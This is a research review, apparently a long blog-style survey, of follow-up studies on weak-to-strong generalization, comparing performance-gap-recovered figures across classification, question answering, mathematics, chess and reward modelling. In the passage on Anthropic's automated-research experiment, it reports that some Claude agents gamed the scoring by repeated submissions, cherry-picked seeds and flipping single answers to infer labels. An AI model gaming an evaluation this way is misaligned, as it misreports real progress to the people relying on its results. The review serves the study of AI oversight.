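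Of the three task families, classification and reward modelling have the most similar setups. Both use soft labels and have two possible answers, so a random guess is right 50% of the time. The known effect of early stopping is too small to explain their difference in PGR. The remaining possible explanations are differences in the final layer, batch size, number of epochs and training data, and the nature of human preferences.

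Burns and colleagues list this contrast as an open question in both versions of the paper. In 2024 they added a possible explanation, that pretrained models may not naturally represent the comparison between two replies. One result gives this some support: reward models reached a PGR of 30–40%, in the range of the other two families, when the team first trained them on the conversations without the ratings and then stopped finetuning at the best point. Finding that point requires the correct answers, so this isn't a usable method, but it shows that reward modelling doesn't have a fixed limit of 10% or 20%.

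## Classification, mathematics and chess in other model families

Researchers outside OpenAI can't rerun the original experiments, because the smaller members of the GPT-4 family are private. Later studies used open-weight models. Students in these studies usually still beat their supervisors, but the original trends with model size are much harder to confirm. On question answering, the effect of a larger student depends on the model family and the measure. On chess, the original decline doesn't clearly reappear.

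### One pair of models on 21 datasets

EleutherAI repeated the classification experiments with Qwen1.5 0.5B as the supervisor and Llama 3 8B as the student. These models come from different companies, Alibaba and Meta, so they differ in design and pretraining data as well as in compute. The team used the 22 original datasets, a second version of one of them, and two additions. Every model was close to perfect on four of these (three ethics datasets and OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions). PGR was positive on the other 21, though it varied a lot among them.

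This is good evidence that the basic effect doesn't depend on OpenAI's models. However, EleutherAI's default training included the confidence loss, so this isn't quite a test of naive finetuning. The team also trained with the ordinary loss, which did worse than the confidence loss on 16 of the 21 datasets.

The confidence loss won 16 of 21 comparisons. If the two losses were equally good, it would win 16 or more about 1.3% of the time, but this calculation ignores the size of the differences. EleutherAI used two tests that take size into account, a paired t-test and a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, and got p-values of .135 and .079. The confidence loss probably had many small wins and a few larger losses.

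Burns and colleagues found large benefits from the confidence loss, mainly for very large students. EleutherAI estimated where its own pair of models would fall on the original grid, assuming that GPT-4 has about 2 trillion parameters, and concluded that the loss had little effect in that region of the original results as well. So the small effect at this scale is not evidence against the large benefits at larger scales.

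EleutherAI also tried several other changes to the training, but none helped consistently. It trained a fresh copy of the student on the first student's answers, penalized the student for being unsure, trained only on examples where the student was unsure, and used simple classifiers on the student's internal activations to replace or remove suspicious labels. EleutherAI suggests that ordinary weak-to-strong training may bring out nearly everything the student knows about these tasks. Unless correct labels taught the student something new, that seems too strong for any dataset where PGR was well below 100%, since the same model did better there when trained on correct labels.

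This study used only one pair of models, so it can show that PGR differs between tasks at a fixed compute gap, but not whether PGR rises or falls as the gap widens.

### Tasks where the models make different mistakes

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tried to predict those differences between tasks. They used EleutherAI's code, including the confidence loss, with four supervisors of 1 to 3 billion parameters and three students of 7 to 9 billion. They ran all 12 pairs on 15 of the original classification tasks. They thought a student has more to learn from a supervisor that gets different questions right.

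To test it, they needed a measure of similarity that doesn't simply reward accuracy. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions even if their mistakes have nothing to do with each other. Goel and colleagues therefore subtract the agreement expected by chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

If the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of a on a yes/no question and the student gives it b, their agreement on that question is ab + (1 − a)(1 − b). The observed agreement is the average over all questions. If the supervisor and student give the correct answer average probabilities of A and B, the expected agreement is AB + (1 − A)(1 − B). With A and B both at 0.9, the expected agreement is 0.82. An observed agreement of 0.91 would give a similarity of (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.5. A similarity of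 0 means the models agree no more than two unrelated models of the same accuracy would.

The team measured how similar the student and supervisor were before weak-to-strong training and compared this with the student's improvement. Improvement here is the student's accuracy after training minus its accuracy before, rather than its gain over the supervisor. The correlation was −0.85, so students tended to improve more on tasks where they had been less similar to their supervisors.

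Much of this correlation can be explained by the student's accuracy before training. A student that can't yet do the task and gives every answer a probability of 50% has a similarity of exactly 0 to any supervisor under the formula, and it also has the most room to improve. Low similarity can therefore simply mean that the student started badly. When Goel and colleagues controlled for the difference in accuracy between the supervisor and the untrained student, the correlation shrank to −0.35. The share of variation that similarity accounts for, which is the square of the correlation, dropped from 72% to 12%.

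The team reports p < 0.01 for the smaller correlation, but I think this overstates the significance if the test treated all 180 training runs as independent.

Similarity depended mostly on the task and hardly at all on which models were paired, so the 180 observations are closer to 15 independent ones. With so few, a correlation of −0.35 could easily arise by chance.

The study also provides little evidence about wide gaps. Goel and colleagues first tried three more supervisors, including Qwen2.5 0.5B, but dropped all three because some students got worse after training on the supervisors' labels. These supervisors were less accurate than the untrained students. Dropping them makes sense for a study of how students improve, but it removes the cases in which a wide gap did harm.

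For the pairs that remained, the averages across all 15 tasks show how much the choice of measure matters:

| | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Student before training | 75.1% |
| Supervisor | 79.2% |
| Student after training on weak labels | 82.5% |
| Ceiling | 86.3% |

From these averages, PGR is about 46% and recovery over the untrained student is 66%.

Goel and colleagues also found that when the supervisor was wrong and the ceiling model was right, the trained students were right 72% of the time (68% to 77% across the 12 pairs). Students therefore corrected most of these errors whether or not the supervisor came from the same family. When the supervisor was right and the ceiling model was wrong, students were right 42% of the time, compared with about 12% when both were wrong, so they had apparently gained some knowledge from their supervisors. The 42% may overstate this, because retraining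 a model on different examples changes about a tenth of its answers, and probably more on questions where models disagree.

### Question answering in two model families

Uzunoğlu and colleagues kept the supervisor fixed and varied the student, the comparison needed to test the original trend. They used two open families, OLMo2 and Qwen3, and the smallest model in each labelled questions from five multiple-choice datasets about science and social situations. The figures below are averages over the five datasets for students trained on unfiltered weak labels. The PGRs are calculated from the published accuracies.

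| Student | Before training | After weak labels | Ceiling | Recovery over the untrained student | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Supervisor: OLMo2-1B (43.1%)** | | | | | |
| OLMo2-1B | 43.1% | 49.0% | 49.6% | 90.8% | 91% |
| OLMo2-7B | 65.1% | 69.3% | 73.8% | 48.3% | 85% |
| OLMo2-13B | 73.8% | 74.7% | 81.2% | 12.2% | 83% |
| **Supervisor: Qwen3-0.6B (52.6%)** | | | | | |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 52.6% | 59.2% | 61.9% | 71.0% | 71% |
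| Qwen3-1.7B | 69.1% | 74.0% | 74.8% | 86.0% | 96% |
| Qwen3-4B | 72.0% | 78.5% | 80.6% | 75.6% | 93% |
| Qwen3-8B | 77.3% | 83.8% | 85.2% | 82.3% | 96% |
| Qwen3-14B | 79.4% | 86.0% | 87.0% | 86.8% | 97% |

In the OLMo2 family, recovery falls sharply as the student grows, but PGR barely changes. The 13B student already outscored its supervisor by 30.7 points before any training, a PGR of 81%. Training on weak labels raised the PGR only to 83%.

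Most of the collapse in recovery comes from OpenBookQA. On that dataset, training on weak labels lowered the 13B student's accuracy from 65.4% to 54.2%, while training on correct labels raised it to 80.0%. Averaged over the other four datasets, recovery is 93% for the 1B student, 68% for the 7B and 70% for the 13B, so it still drops after 1B but not between 7B and 13B.

It's unclear why the OpenBookQA result was so poor. The supervisor scored only 33.4%, so about two thirds of its labels were probably wrong, but it scored the same on ARC-Challenge, a set of harder science questions, and the 13B student improved there. The amount of training may have mattered, because Uzunoğlu and colleagues set the number of training examples equal to the number of correct weak labels, up to 2,000, so students saw more wrong labels on datasets with more questions. Something about OLMo2 must matter too, since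 Qwen3-0.6B scored just 38.6% on OpenBookQA and its 14B student still recovered 85%.

In the Qwen3 family, recovery stays between 71% and 87%, with no decline up to 14B. PGR is lowest for the smallest student and above 90% for the rest. This is compatible with the rise that Burns and colleagues found on classification, but PGRs this close to 100% leave little room for a trend.

Unlike in the original design, these supervisors were pretrained models that had not been finetuned on the task. In the first row for each family, a model therefore learns from the answers it gave before any finetuning on the task. OLMo2-1B gained 5.9 points this way, nearly as much as the 6.5 it gained from correct labels. Its own answers can't have contained new facts, so the training presumably helped it express what it already knew. The larger students may have benefited in the same way. If so, high recovery partly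 reflects how little else they could learn from correct labels.

Question format also matters, because two studies can use the same dataset and still test very different tasks. EleutherAI's 0.5B supervisor was almost perfect on OpenBookQA after the team converted the dataset to yes/no questions and finetuned the model on correct answers. Qwen3-0.6B, also finetuned on correct answers, reached just 47.8% on the multiple-choice version.

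### Other comparisons across model sizes

In *Weak to Strong Generalization for Large Language Models with Multi-Capabilities*, Zhou, Shen and Cheng (2025) trained students on eight kinds of task at once, including arithmetic word problems, robot planning, fact-checking and reasoning about time. The models, all from the Qwen1.5 family, had to write answers that exactly matched the key. With a 0.5B supervisor, naive finetuning recovered about 30% of the accuracy gap. Average accuracy rose with student size, but PGR was slightly lower for the 7B student than for smaller ones.

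That is the opposite of the original trend on classification, though the change is small and the average mixes very different tasks. Better supervisors still produced better students, as in the original work. Zhou and colleagues also found that giving one skill worse labels had little effect on the others, so training on several tasks together probably isn't what kept PGR low.

The same team later tested students of up to 72 billion parameters and concluded that recovery improves as the difference in scale grows. Their design doesn't support this, because the size ratio between student and supervisor didn't rise steadily as the models got larger. Each supervisor taught the next model in the series, so both models changed at every step, and the student was 3.6, 2.2, 1.8, 4.6 and then 2.3 times the size of its supervisor.

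Results from other kinds of training are also mixed. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025), which uses a modified method to align models with human preferences, reports larger improvements when a 7B model supervises another 7B model than when a 1.5B model does. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) uses weak teachers during pretraining instead of finetuning. Every smaller teacher made an 8B student worse at predicting text like its training data, but weaker teachers helped with unfamiliar text and later tasks.

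### Mathematics

The mathematics experiments by Uzunoğlu and colleagues used reinforcement learning. The student writes several solutions to a problem, and training favours those whose final answer matches the weak label. The team trained on competition problems and tested on AIME, a difficult American school competition. These are the results without trust filtering:

| Supervisor (accuracy) | Student | Before training | After weak labels | Ceiling | Recovery |
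|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B (4.3%) | Qwen3-4B | 10.9% | 19.6% | 22.9% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B (4.3%) | Qwen3-8B | 18.9% | 26.0% | 27.4% | 83.5% |
| Qwen3-4B (10.9%) | Qwen3-8B | 18.9% | 27.2% | 28.7% | 84.7% |
| Qwen3-8B (18.9%) | Qwen3-8B | 18.9% | 26.8% | 28.4% | 83.2% |

Widening the capability gap by using a weaker supervisor barely changes the 8B student's score. The student ends up at 26% or 27% whether its labels come from a model that solves 4% of AIME problems or from a copy of itself.

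Wrong labels may do less harm in reinforcement learning than in ordinary finetuning, where the student learns to reproduce the wrong answer directly. A wrong answer to a mathematics problem could be almost any number, so the student will rarely produce the same one. When none of its solutions match the label, none are rewarded, and the label does little damage.

The labels may hardly matter in the Qwen3 pairs, since earlier work had found that Qwen models can improve at mathematics under reinforcement learning even when the rewards are spurious. To check this, Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on labels from Google's Gemma 3 1B. On a test of 500 problems, the student's accuracy fell from 45.8% to 43.0%, while training on correct labels raised it to 51.7%. Recovery was −47%, and the student finished slightly below its supervisor's 43.5%. With so few problems, the 2.8-point fall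 could be noise, but the student showed no sign of the 7- to 9-point improvement seen in every Qwen3 pair.

The baseline was also partly filtered. For mathematics, the team grouped problems by difficulty and used the model's accuracy in each group to decide how many to include, which required knowing the correct answers.

Ordinary finetuning on written solutions gave much less even results, as Shi, Cheng and colleagues found in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025). They used two pairs in which the student was roughly nine times the size of its supervisor. The supervisors were the developers' own chat models, and the tests were GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and the harder MATH. Naive finetuning gave these PGRs:

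| | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8B to 70B | 7% | 36% |
| DeepSeek, 7B to 67B | 51% | 66% |

Pairs of models with similar differences in size had very different accuracy gaps. On GSM8K, the published accuracies and PGRs imply a gap of about 27 points for DeepSeek but less than 6 for Llama 3. With 1,319 test problems, Llama's PGR of 7% has a standard error of roughly 30 percentage points, so it is too imprecise to support much of a conclusion. Shi and colleagues also raised PGR to at least 90% in all four cases by removing questions that the supervisor labeled inconsistently, then adding some of them back with the student's own answers. The low scores therefore did not reflect a fixed limit on what these students could learn from weak supervision.

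### Chess

The chess experiments by Uzunoğlu and colleagues are the closest available test of the original decline. They used 50,000 puzzles from Lichess, the same number as Burns and colleagues, and students again had to write the best move. The PGRs are again calculated from the published accuracies:

| Student | After weak labels | Ceiling | Gain over supervisor | Recovery over the untrained student | PGR |
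|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Supervisor: OLMo2-1B (28.5%)** | | | | | |
| OLMo2-1B | 34.7% | 37.7% | 6.2 points | 92.0% | 67% |
| OLMo2-7B | 37.0% | 52.9% | 8.5 points | 69.9% | 35% |
| OLMo2-13B | 38.3% | 54.5% | 9.8 points | 70.3% | 38% |
| **Supervisor: Qwen3-0.6B (6.9%)** | | | | | |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 10.6% | 14.9% | 3.7 points | 71.1% | 46% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 22.1% | 23.0% | 15.2 points | 96.1% | 94% |
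| Qwen3-4B | 27.0% | 36.3% | 20.1 points | 74.4% | 68% |
| Qwen3-8B | 33.7% | 37.0% | 26.8 points | 91.1% | 89% |
| Qwen3-14B | 38.1% | 39.9% | 31.2 points | 95.5% | 95% |

The OLMo2 results somewhat resemble the original ones. Student accuracy is nearly flat while the ceiling rises by 17 points, and PGR is much lower for the two larger students than for the smallest. But PGR falls only between the student the same size as its supervisor and the one seven times larger, and it rises slightly from 7B to 13B. The Qwen3 results are very different from the original ones. Student accuracy rises with every increase in student size, and the largest student has the highest PGR.

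Test-set noise can't explain the contrast. The smallest non-zero accuracy in the paper, 0.0069%, implies a test set of about 14,500 puzzles, so the standard error of each accuracy is at most 0.4 points. Accuracy could vary more than that between training runs, so the dip at Qwen3-4B may not mean much.

These results also suggest that having mostly wrong labels does not by itself explain why students fail at chess. Qwen3-0.6B solved 6.9% of the puzzles, so more than nine in ten of its labels were probably wrong, yet its 14B student came within two points of the ceiling. Although OLMo2-1B was four times as accurate, its larger students fell far short of the ceiling.

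Differences from the original setup could account for this. Students got a list of pieces instead of the moves so far, and they made one pass over the puzzles instead of five, which gave them less opportunity to learn the supervisor's errors. The supervisors had only brief finetuning, on 10,000 correctly labelled puzzles.

The untrained models' score of 0% may matter most, since they often failed to write a valid move. Training on weak labels teaches the student how to write a move even when the labelled move is bad, and the student can then use whatever chess ability it already has. Results with correct labels fit this explanation. Qwen3-4B scored 4% after training on 5,000 puzzles and 28% after 10,000, which looks more like learning the answer format than a sudden improvement at chess. In the original experiments, the models could already play from the move list, so they had less to gain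 from learning the format.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues didn't include a baseline student trained on random legal moves, which would help to separate the two effects. If such a student did nearly as well as the students above, we could learn little from the high PGRs about weak supervision of chess.

### Filtering the labels

Their paper mainly aimed to improve on these results with a trust function, a small network that estimates whether each weak label is correct. The network uses the supervisor's internal activations at the end of its answer, which can contain signs of an error that the answer itself doesn't show. The team trains it on questions with known answers, uses it to score the weak labels on new questions, and finetunes the student on only the highest-scoring labels. On question answering, this raised recovery for the 13B OLMo2 student from 12% to 96%.

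That number may partly reflect overlap between the trust function's training data and the test questions. The trust function learned from about 100,000 MMLU training questions, some of which come from other datasets, including ARC and OpenBookQA. It detected the OLMo2 supervisor's errors almost perfectly on those two datasets, with AUCs of at least 0.996, but reached only 0.78 and 0.69 on the other two. It had probably seen many of the ARC and OpenBookQA questions with their answers. OpenBookQA also accounts for most of the 13B student's poor result, so the overlap may explain much of the improvement there.

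The chess experiments avoid the problem by using separate puzzles, and they help explain the OLMo2 results. Filtering gave the OLMo2 students labels that were 93% correct, but the 7B and 13B models still reached only 41.2% and 41.5%, more than 11 points below their ceilings, so wrong labels can't be the main reason they fell short. The choice of puzzles is a more likely reason, since a filter that keeps puzzles the supervisor gets right will tend to keep easy ones. The team confirmed this tendency for Qwen3-0.6B.

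Easy puzzles didn't hold back the Qwen3 students, however. The 14B model scored 44.1% with filtered labels, above its ceiling of 39.9%, which in these experiments is the score from training on one random selection of correctly labelled puzzles. When the team kept the filtered puzzles but corrected every label, the model scored 43.6%, so nearly all of the advantage came from which puzzles it saw.

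## Preference data and reward models in other model families

Reward modelling was the weakest task family in the original experiments, with a PGR of about 10%. Later results with open models vary much more. Under naive finetuning, some reward models recovered nearly all of the accuracy gap, and others ended up worse than their supervisors. Some of this variation is real, but a lot of it arises because PGR divides by the accuracy gap, which in these cases was only a point or two.

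### Why preference data is hard to score

Disagreement between raters limits how accurate a reward model can be. *RMGAP* (2026) tested 24 reward models on pairs of replies that differed in style but not in correctness. The best model picked the preferred reply 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The benchmark deliberately covers a wide range of preferences, so 70% isn't a ceiling in the sense used for PGR. But ceilings on ordinary preference datasets can be nearly as low. On four of the six datasets that Le and colleagues used, an 8-billion-parameter model scored between 71% and 79% after finetuning on each dataset's own labels.

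Much smaller models come close to these scores. Telling a helpful reply from a rambling one presumably takes little ability, and raters would probably disagree on many of the remaining pairs. The supervisor's score can therefore be within a point or two of the ceiling.

When the gap is small, estimating PGR precisely takes a very large test set. Suppose the gap is 3 points, accuracies are around 75% and PGR is 50%. For PGR to have a standard error of 10 percentage points, each accuracy would need a standard error of about a quarter of a point. That takes roughly 31,000 test comparisons if the errors are independent. Fewer would do in practice, because all the models answer the same items. The test sets in Le and colleagues' study have between 915 and 2,332 comparisons.

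The ceiling is also a less reliable upper limit for preference data than for tasks with factual answers. A model finetuned on "correct" preference labels is trained to treat every recorded choice as certain, even if the rater nearly chose the other response. A student trained on soft labels gets the supervisor's probabilities, and a probability of 0.55 describes a near tie more accurately than a label of 1. The student can therefore beat its ceiling even if it has no knowledge that the ceiling model lacks.

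### Two pairs of models on six datasets

Le and colleagues used six datasets, three on helpfulness and three on harmlessness. Qwen3 1.7B supervised Qwen3 8B, and Llama 3.2 1B supervised Llama 3.1 8B. The weak labels were soft, and every model trained for three epochs without early stopping. The table shows results for naive finetuning with training and test items from the same dataset. Gaps and gains are in percentage points, averaged over three runs, and the PGRs in the last row are calculated from the average gap and the average gain.

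| Dataset | Llama gap | Llama gain | Llama PGR | Qwen3 gap | Qwen3 gain | Qwen3 PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 5.31 | 1.71 | 32% | 3.49 | −3.06 | −88% |
| HH-RLHF, helpful | 3.17 | 3.13 | 99% | 0.26 | 0.45 | 173% |
| UltraFeedback | 2.37 | 1.74 | 73% | 0.46 | −0.41 | −89% |
| HH-RLHF, harmless | 2.52 | 3.09 | 123% | 0.92 | 1.48 | 161% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 3.36 | 4.91 | 146% | 0.08 | 0.82 | 1,025% |
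| RAIL | 1.85 | 1.03 | 56% | 2.67 | −0.51 | −19% |
| Average | 3.10 | 2.60 | 84% | 1.31 | −0.21 | −16% |

The Llama student beat its supervisor on all six datasets and recovered most of the gap on average, so a PGR of 10% isn't typical of reward modelling in general. The Qwen3 student did worse than its supervisor on half of the datasets. Its clearest failure was on HelpSteer3, where the gap was 3.5 points and the student scored 3.1 points below its supervisor, a difference of about 28 of the 915 test comparisons. Both students beat their ceilings on the harmless half of HH-RLHF and on PKU-SafeRLHF, and the Qwen3 student also beat its ceiling on the helpful half of HH-RLHF.

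Several things could explain why the Llama student did so much better than the students in the original experiments. The Llama models were Meta's chat versions, already trained on human preferences, whereas Burns and colleagues started from models that had only been pretrained. The datasets are public, so the models may have seen similar comparisons before. UltraFeedback's preferences come from GPT-4 rather than from people, which may make them more consistent. A wide gap does not explain the Qwen3 losses, because the Qwen3 student was less than five times the size of its supervisor, while the Llama student was about eight times the size of its supervisor.

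The most extreme PGRs come from other training methods. With the confidence loss, the Qwen3 student reached a PGR of 1,537.5% on PKU-SafeRLHF. The supervisor scored 87.97%, the ceiling model 88.05% and the student 89.20%, so PGR is 1.23 divided by 0.08. Of the 1,222 test comparisons, the student got 15 more right than the supervisor did, and the ceiling model got one more right than the supervisor did. With the same student results, PGR would have been undefined if the ceiling model had got one fewer right, and about −1,500% if it had got two fewer right.

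The opposite extreme, a PGR of −1,315.4%, comes from a method called SEAM, in which the strong model writes reasons based on stated principles and the weak model then picks the label. On the helpful half of HH-RLHF, the Qwen3 supervisor scored 71.05%, the ceiling was 71.31% and the student scored 67.63%. The student scored only 3.4 points below its supervisor, but the PGR is extreme because the supervisor was just 0.26 points below the ceiling. On the harmless half, the student's shortfall was more than four times as large, at 14.7 points, yet the PGR was only somewhat lower, at about −1,600%.

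### Testing on a different dataset

A reward model is of little use if it works only on the kind of comparison it was trained on. Le and colleagues therefore tested each student on the other two datasets in its category, for a total of 24 combinations across both pairs of models. They conclude that students can look successful on the dataset they were trained on and still fail to transfer to others.

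On datasets they had not trained on, naive students scored an average of 6.4 points below the ceiling, which is a strong model finetuned on correct labels from the test dataset. Most of this shortfall came from the change of dataset. A strong model finetuned on correct labels from the student's own dataset would score 5.2 points below the ceiling, and using weak labels instead lowered the score by another 1.15. On the datasets they trained on, naive students scored 1.0 points below the ceiling, so weak supervision lowered scores by about the same amount on familiar and unfamiliar data.

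The students' lead over their supervisors was larger on unfamiliar datasets, because the change of dataset lowered the supervisors' accuracy more than the students'. In the published accuracies, naive students beat their supervisors in 22 of the 24 combinations on unfamiliar datasets, by 2.4 points on average, compared with 1.2 points on familiar ones. If the ceiling is the strong model trained on correct labels from the same source, the average accuracies give a PGR of 68% on unfamiliar datasets and 54% on familiar ones.

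The datasets give very different examples of a good reply, and may reflect different standards. The preferred reply averages 389 tokens in HelpSteer3 and 56 in the helpful half of HH-RLHF. HelpSteer3 collects graded judgements from several annotators, whereas HH-RLHF records a single choice. A Llama student trained on HelpSteer3's weak labels scored 54.4% on HH-RLHF, barely better than guessing, and training on correct labels raised this only to 61.0%.

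*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) offers a partial explanation. In one experiment, simple reward models were trained on 10,000 comparisons from each of four datasets and evaluated on UltraFeedback's test comparisons. Their accuracy depended on how clearly they separated good replies from bad ones and on how well their training comparisons covered the kind found in the test, so even correctly labeled data can cover the wrong comparisons.

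Training on another dataset can also raise a model's score. Qwen3 8B scored 88.05% on PKU-SafeRLHF after training on that dataset's own correct labels, but 95.34% after training on RAIL's. Llama 3.1 8B scored 89.28% and 96.48%, respectively. The score used as the ceiling on PKU-SafeRLHF is therefore about 7 points below what these models can reach. With the RAIL-trained model as the ceiling, the student with a PGR of 1,537.5% would have a PGR of 17%.

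A reward model usually has to choose among several replies rather than two. In a small test on UltraFeedback, Le and colleagues had naive Llama students pick the best of four replies. The student trained on UltraFeedback's weak labels was right 53.6% of the time, and those trained on the other two helpfulness datasets were right about 45% of the time. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. All three students were clearly useful, but training on a different dataset lowered accuracy by 8 or 9 points.

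### Better training on the same labels

Le and colleagues improved recovery considerably by adding a penalty that discourages the student's internal representations from drifting from those it had before finetuning. That a change in training method helped this much suggests that the preferences themselves weren't what limited recovery. On familiar datasets, the average shortfall from the ceiling went from 1.0 points to slightly less than zero. On HelpSteer3, the Qwen3 student's 3.1-point loss became a gain of 0.3 points. Stopping early was less reliable. On the same dataset, it raised the Llama student's gain from 1.7 points to 2.5 but increased the Qwen3 student's loss from 3.1 points to 3.8.

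Wen and colleagues used Qwen1.5-0.5B to supervise Qwen3-4B on three yes/no tasks: whether people prefer one chat reply to another, whether a solution to a mathematics problem is correct, and whether a piece of code is correct. They scored students on held-out items from both familiar and unfamiliar sources. For chat preferences, the familiar items came from HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, and the unfamiliar ones from two separate benchmarks.

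Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods, including naive finetuning and training only on labels the supervisor was confident about. Their best PGR on chat preferences was 23%. Most of the baselines scored around 20% across the three tasks, so preferences weren't much harder than the other two tasks for ordinary methods in this set-up. Burns and colleagues found a large difference between reward modelling and classification, but their reward models scored each reply separately, whereas here the student could compare the two replies directly, as in any other yes/no question.

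The team then gave the problem to nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents that could propose ideas, run experiments and share results with each other. After five days and 800 hours of combined work, the agents reached a PGR of 97% on chat preferences with the same supervisor, student and data.

Some of the agents' methods are surprisingly simple. One trains the student for two passes on the half of the examples with the most confident weak labels, then for three passes on all of them at half the learning rate. This method reached 68%, nearly three times the best human-tuned result. Another reached 78%. It uses the supervisor's confidence and the untrained student's predictions to estimate how likely each weak label is to be wrong, replaces each label with a corrected probability, and repeats the process after a round of training.

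A third method reached 93% and relies much less on the supervisor. Without using labels, it searches the student's activations for a direction that gives opposite answers when the two replies swap places. The weak labels then determine which end of the direction means "better", and the student trains mostly on examples where the direction and the weak labels agree. A high PGR from such a method is good evidence that the student already had the ability, but weaker evidence that students can learn a lot from a weak supervisor, since much of the information comes from the student itself.

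The scores probably overstate how well the methods work. The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so the test set in effect became part of their development data. Some agents tried many random starting points and kept the one that happened to score best. Others changed a single answer to work out the correct label from whether the score rose. Anthropic disqualified the entries it caught gaming the set-up, but honest trial and error against the same test set also inflates the best score.

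Results on new tasks are therefore better evidence. Wen and colleagues took two methods developed on chat preferences and applied them to mathematics and code, allowing new training settings but no changes to the methods. The best method achieved a PGR of 94% on mathematics and 47% on code. Its code result was about twice that of the best human-tuned method. The second-best method achieved 75% on mathematics but reduced performance on code. This second method depends heavily on what the student can do without training, and Qwen3-4B was much weaker at judging code than at judging mathematics.

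The team also tried one of the agents' methods on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, using a dataset of helpfulness preferences. Accuracy improved by 0.5 points, which was within noise. Anthropic's announcement calls this the agents' most effective method, but the technical account identifies it as the label-correction method, which had a PGR of 78%. The main obstacle was that the untrained model's preferences between the two replies were too weak to correct many labels. The team had only asked it to answer "A" or "B" immediately, and suspects that letting it reason first would have worked better. A gain of 0.5 points isn't necessarily a low PGR, since it would be 25% if the accuracy gap were only 2 points.

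These experiments show that low recovery is not inherent to preference data. The same labels gave a PGR of 23% with one method and far more with others. Generous scoring may explain some of that difference, but probably not most of it. Naive finetuning alone doesn't explain low recovery either, since the Llama student recovered most of its gap that way. A low PGR results from the combination of method, model pair and dataset. The trial with Claude Sonnet 4 suggests that a method that improves recovery for one model pair and dataset may do nothing for another.

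### Do gains on preference data shrink as the gap widens?

One pair of models per family can't show how gains change with the capability gap, so studies need to vary model size. *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained reward models from two older open families, using the four sizes of GPT-2 and four Pythia models with between 70 million and 1 billion parameters. The comparisons came from CAI-Harmless, a dataset in which the preferred reply is the more harmless one. The supervisor and student each trained on 4,000 comparisons, and another 4,000 served as the test set.

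This version of the task is easy. In one comparison from the dataset, a user asks how to steal electricity from a utility company. The rejected reply lists methods, and the preferred reply suggests assistance programmes and other legal ways to get affordable energy. Pythia-70M, the smallest model, scored 92.45% after training on correct labels, and the smallest GPT-2 scored 90.95%. Even a perfect strong model would therefore beat Pythia-70M by only 7.6 points and GPT-2 by 9.1.

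Yao and colleagues found that a given student's accuracy rose as its supervisor got larger. This is an effect of supervisor quality. Because the supervisor's own accuracy also rose, the result doesn't show that a narrower gap improved the gain or the PGR.

Weak-to-strong gains also depend on training length. When the smallest GPT-2 supervised the larger ones, extra passes over its labels lowered the students' accuracy, and the largest, GPT-2-XL, eventually fell below its supervisor's 90.95%. A curve of accuracy against student size can therefore look quite different after one pass than after several.

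Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Super(ficial)-Alignment*, used the same dataset and amounts of data. They paired the GPT-2 models with one another and with two larger students, OPT-2.7B and OPT-6.7B. The study mainly examines students trained on two conflicting goals, but it includes a baseline trained only for harmlessness. After a single pass over the weak labels, student reward models beat their supervisors in most pairs. Students from a different family, several times larger than any supervisor, could still benefit. However, each result comes from one training run, and the accuracies are so close together that small differences in PGR mean little.

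The same study reports worse results for training models directly on preferences than for building reward models. Its main method, SimPO, trains a model to give the preferred reply a higher probability than the rejected one. With GPT-2-Base and GPT-2-Medium as supervisors, students failed to match their supervisors' accuracy, and using larger supervisors didn't consistently fix this.

The SimPO students failed, although reward models with similar gaps in size mostly succeeded. The reward models were trained on the supervisor's probabilities, while the SimPO students were trained on hard labels, which record only which reply the supervisor preferred. The SimPO students were also first trained to write the replies that the supervisor had chosen. The study doesn't separate these factors, so the failure can't be attributed to the gap, the hard labels or SimPO itself.

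*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* moves further from reward modelling by training students on text that the weak model writes. To generate this text, the method compares the weak model before and after preference training and favours words that the training made more probable. The resulting replies express the learned preferences more strongly than the weak model's ordinary output. The student first learns to imitate these replies and then to prefer them to its own.

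The scores are average win rates against GPT-4 models on two sets of chat prompts, with GPT-4 as the judge. Qwen2.5-7B scored 35.2% before training and 52.7% after learning from a 3B model with the contrastive method. When it instead imitated the replies of the preference-trained 3B model, it scored 35.9%, slightly below that model's own 37.8%. When it imitated the 3B model from before preference training, its score fell to 23.4%. Imitation teaches the student to write like its weak supervisor, whereas a reward model only has to learn the supervisor's choices.

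The paper reports two comparisons that seem to conflict. A 7B student improved more with a 7B supervisor than with a 1.5B one, which the paper attributes to the smaller capability gap. But a 7B student with a 3B supervisor also improved more than a 3B student with a 1.5B supervisor, which the paper attributes to larger students making better use of the training.

Only the supervisor changes in the first comparison, so a better supervisor could explain the result without any separate penalty for a wide gap. Both models change in the second, but the gap is almost constant, with the student 2.3 times the size of its supervisor in one pair and twice the size in the other. Either the larger student or the better supervisor could explain the improvement.

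The paper also says that its method works better when a model learns from itself than when it learns from a weaker one. This is true of its Qwen models, whose average scores rose by 22.7 points for the 3B model teaching itself and 17.5 for the 7B model taught by a weaker one. But its Llama models gained less from self-teaching (12.8 points) than from a weaker teacher (15.1). All these gains are measured from the untrained student, and there is no ceiling score, so they can't be converted into PGR.

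A cleaner test of the contrastive method would compare 3B and 7B students that both learn from the 1.5B model, and report a ceiling for each student. A test with reward models would also need accuracy gaps wide enough to measure, which rules out most of the dataset and model combinations above.

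## Whether the student copies the supervisor's errors

A student that copied every weak label would score exactly as well as its supervisor, for a PGR of zero. Any gain therefore comes from departing from the labels. Burns and colleagues also found that larger students repeat fewer of their supervisors' mistakes. Together, these two facts suggest a simple explanation of how gains vary:
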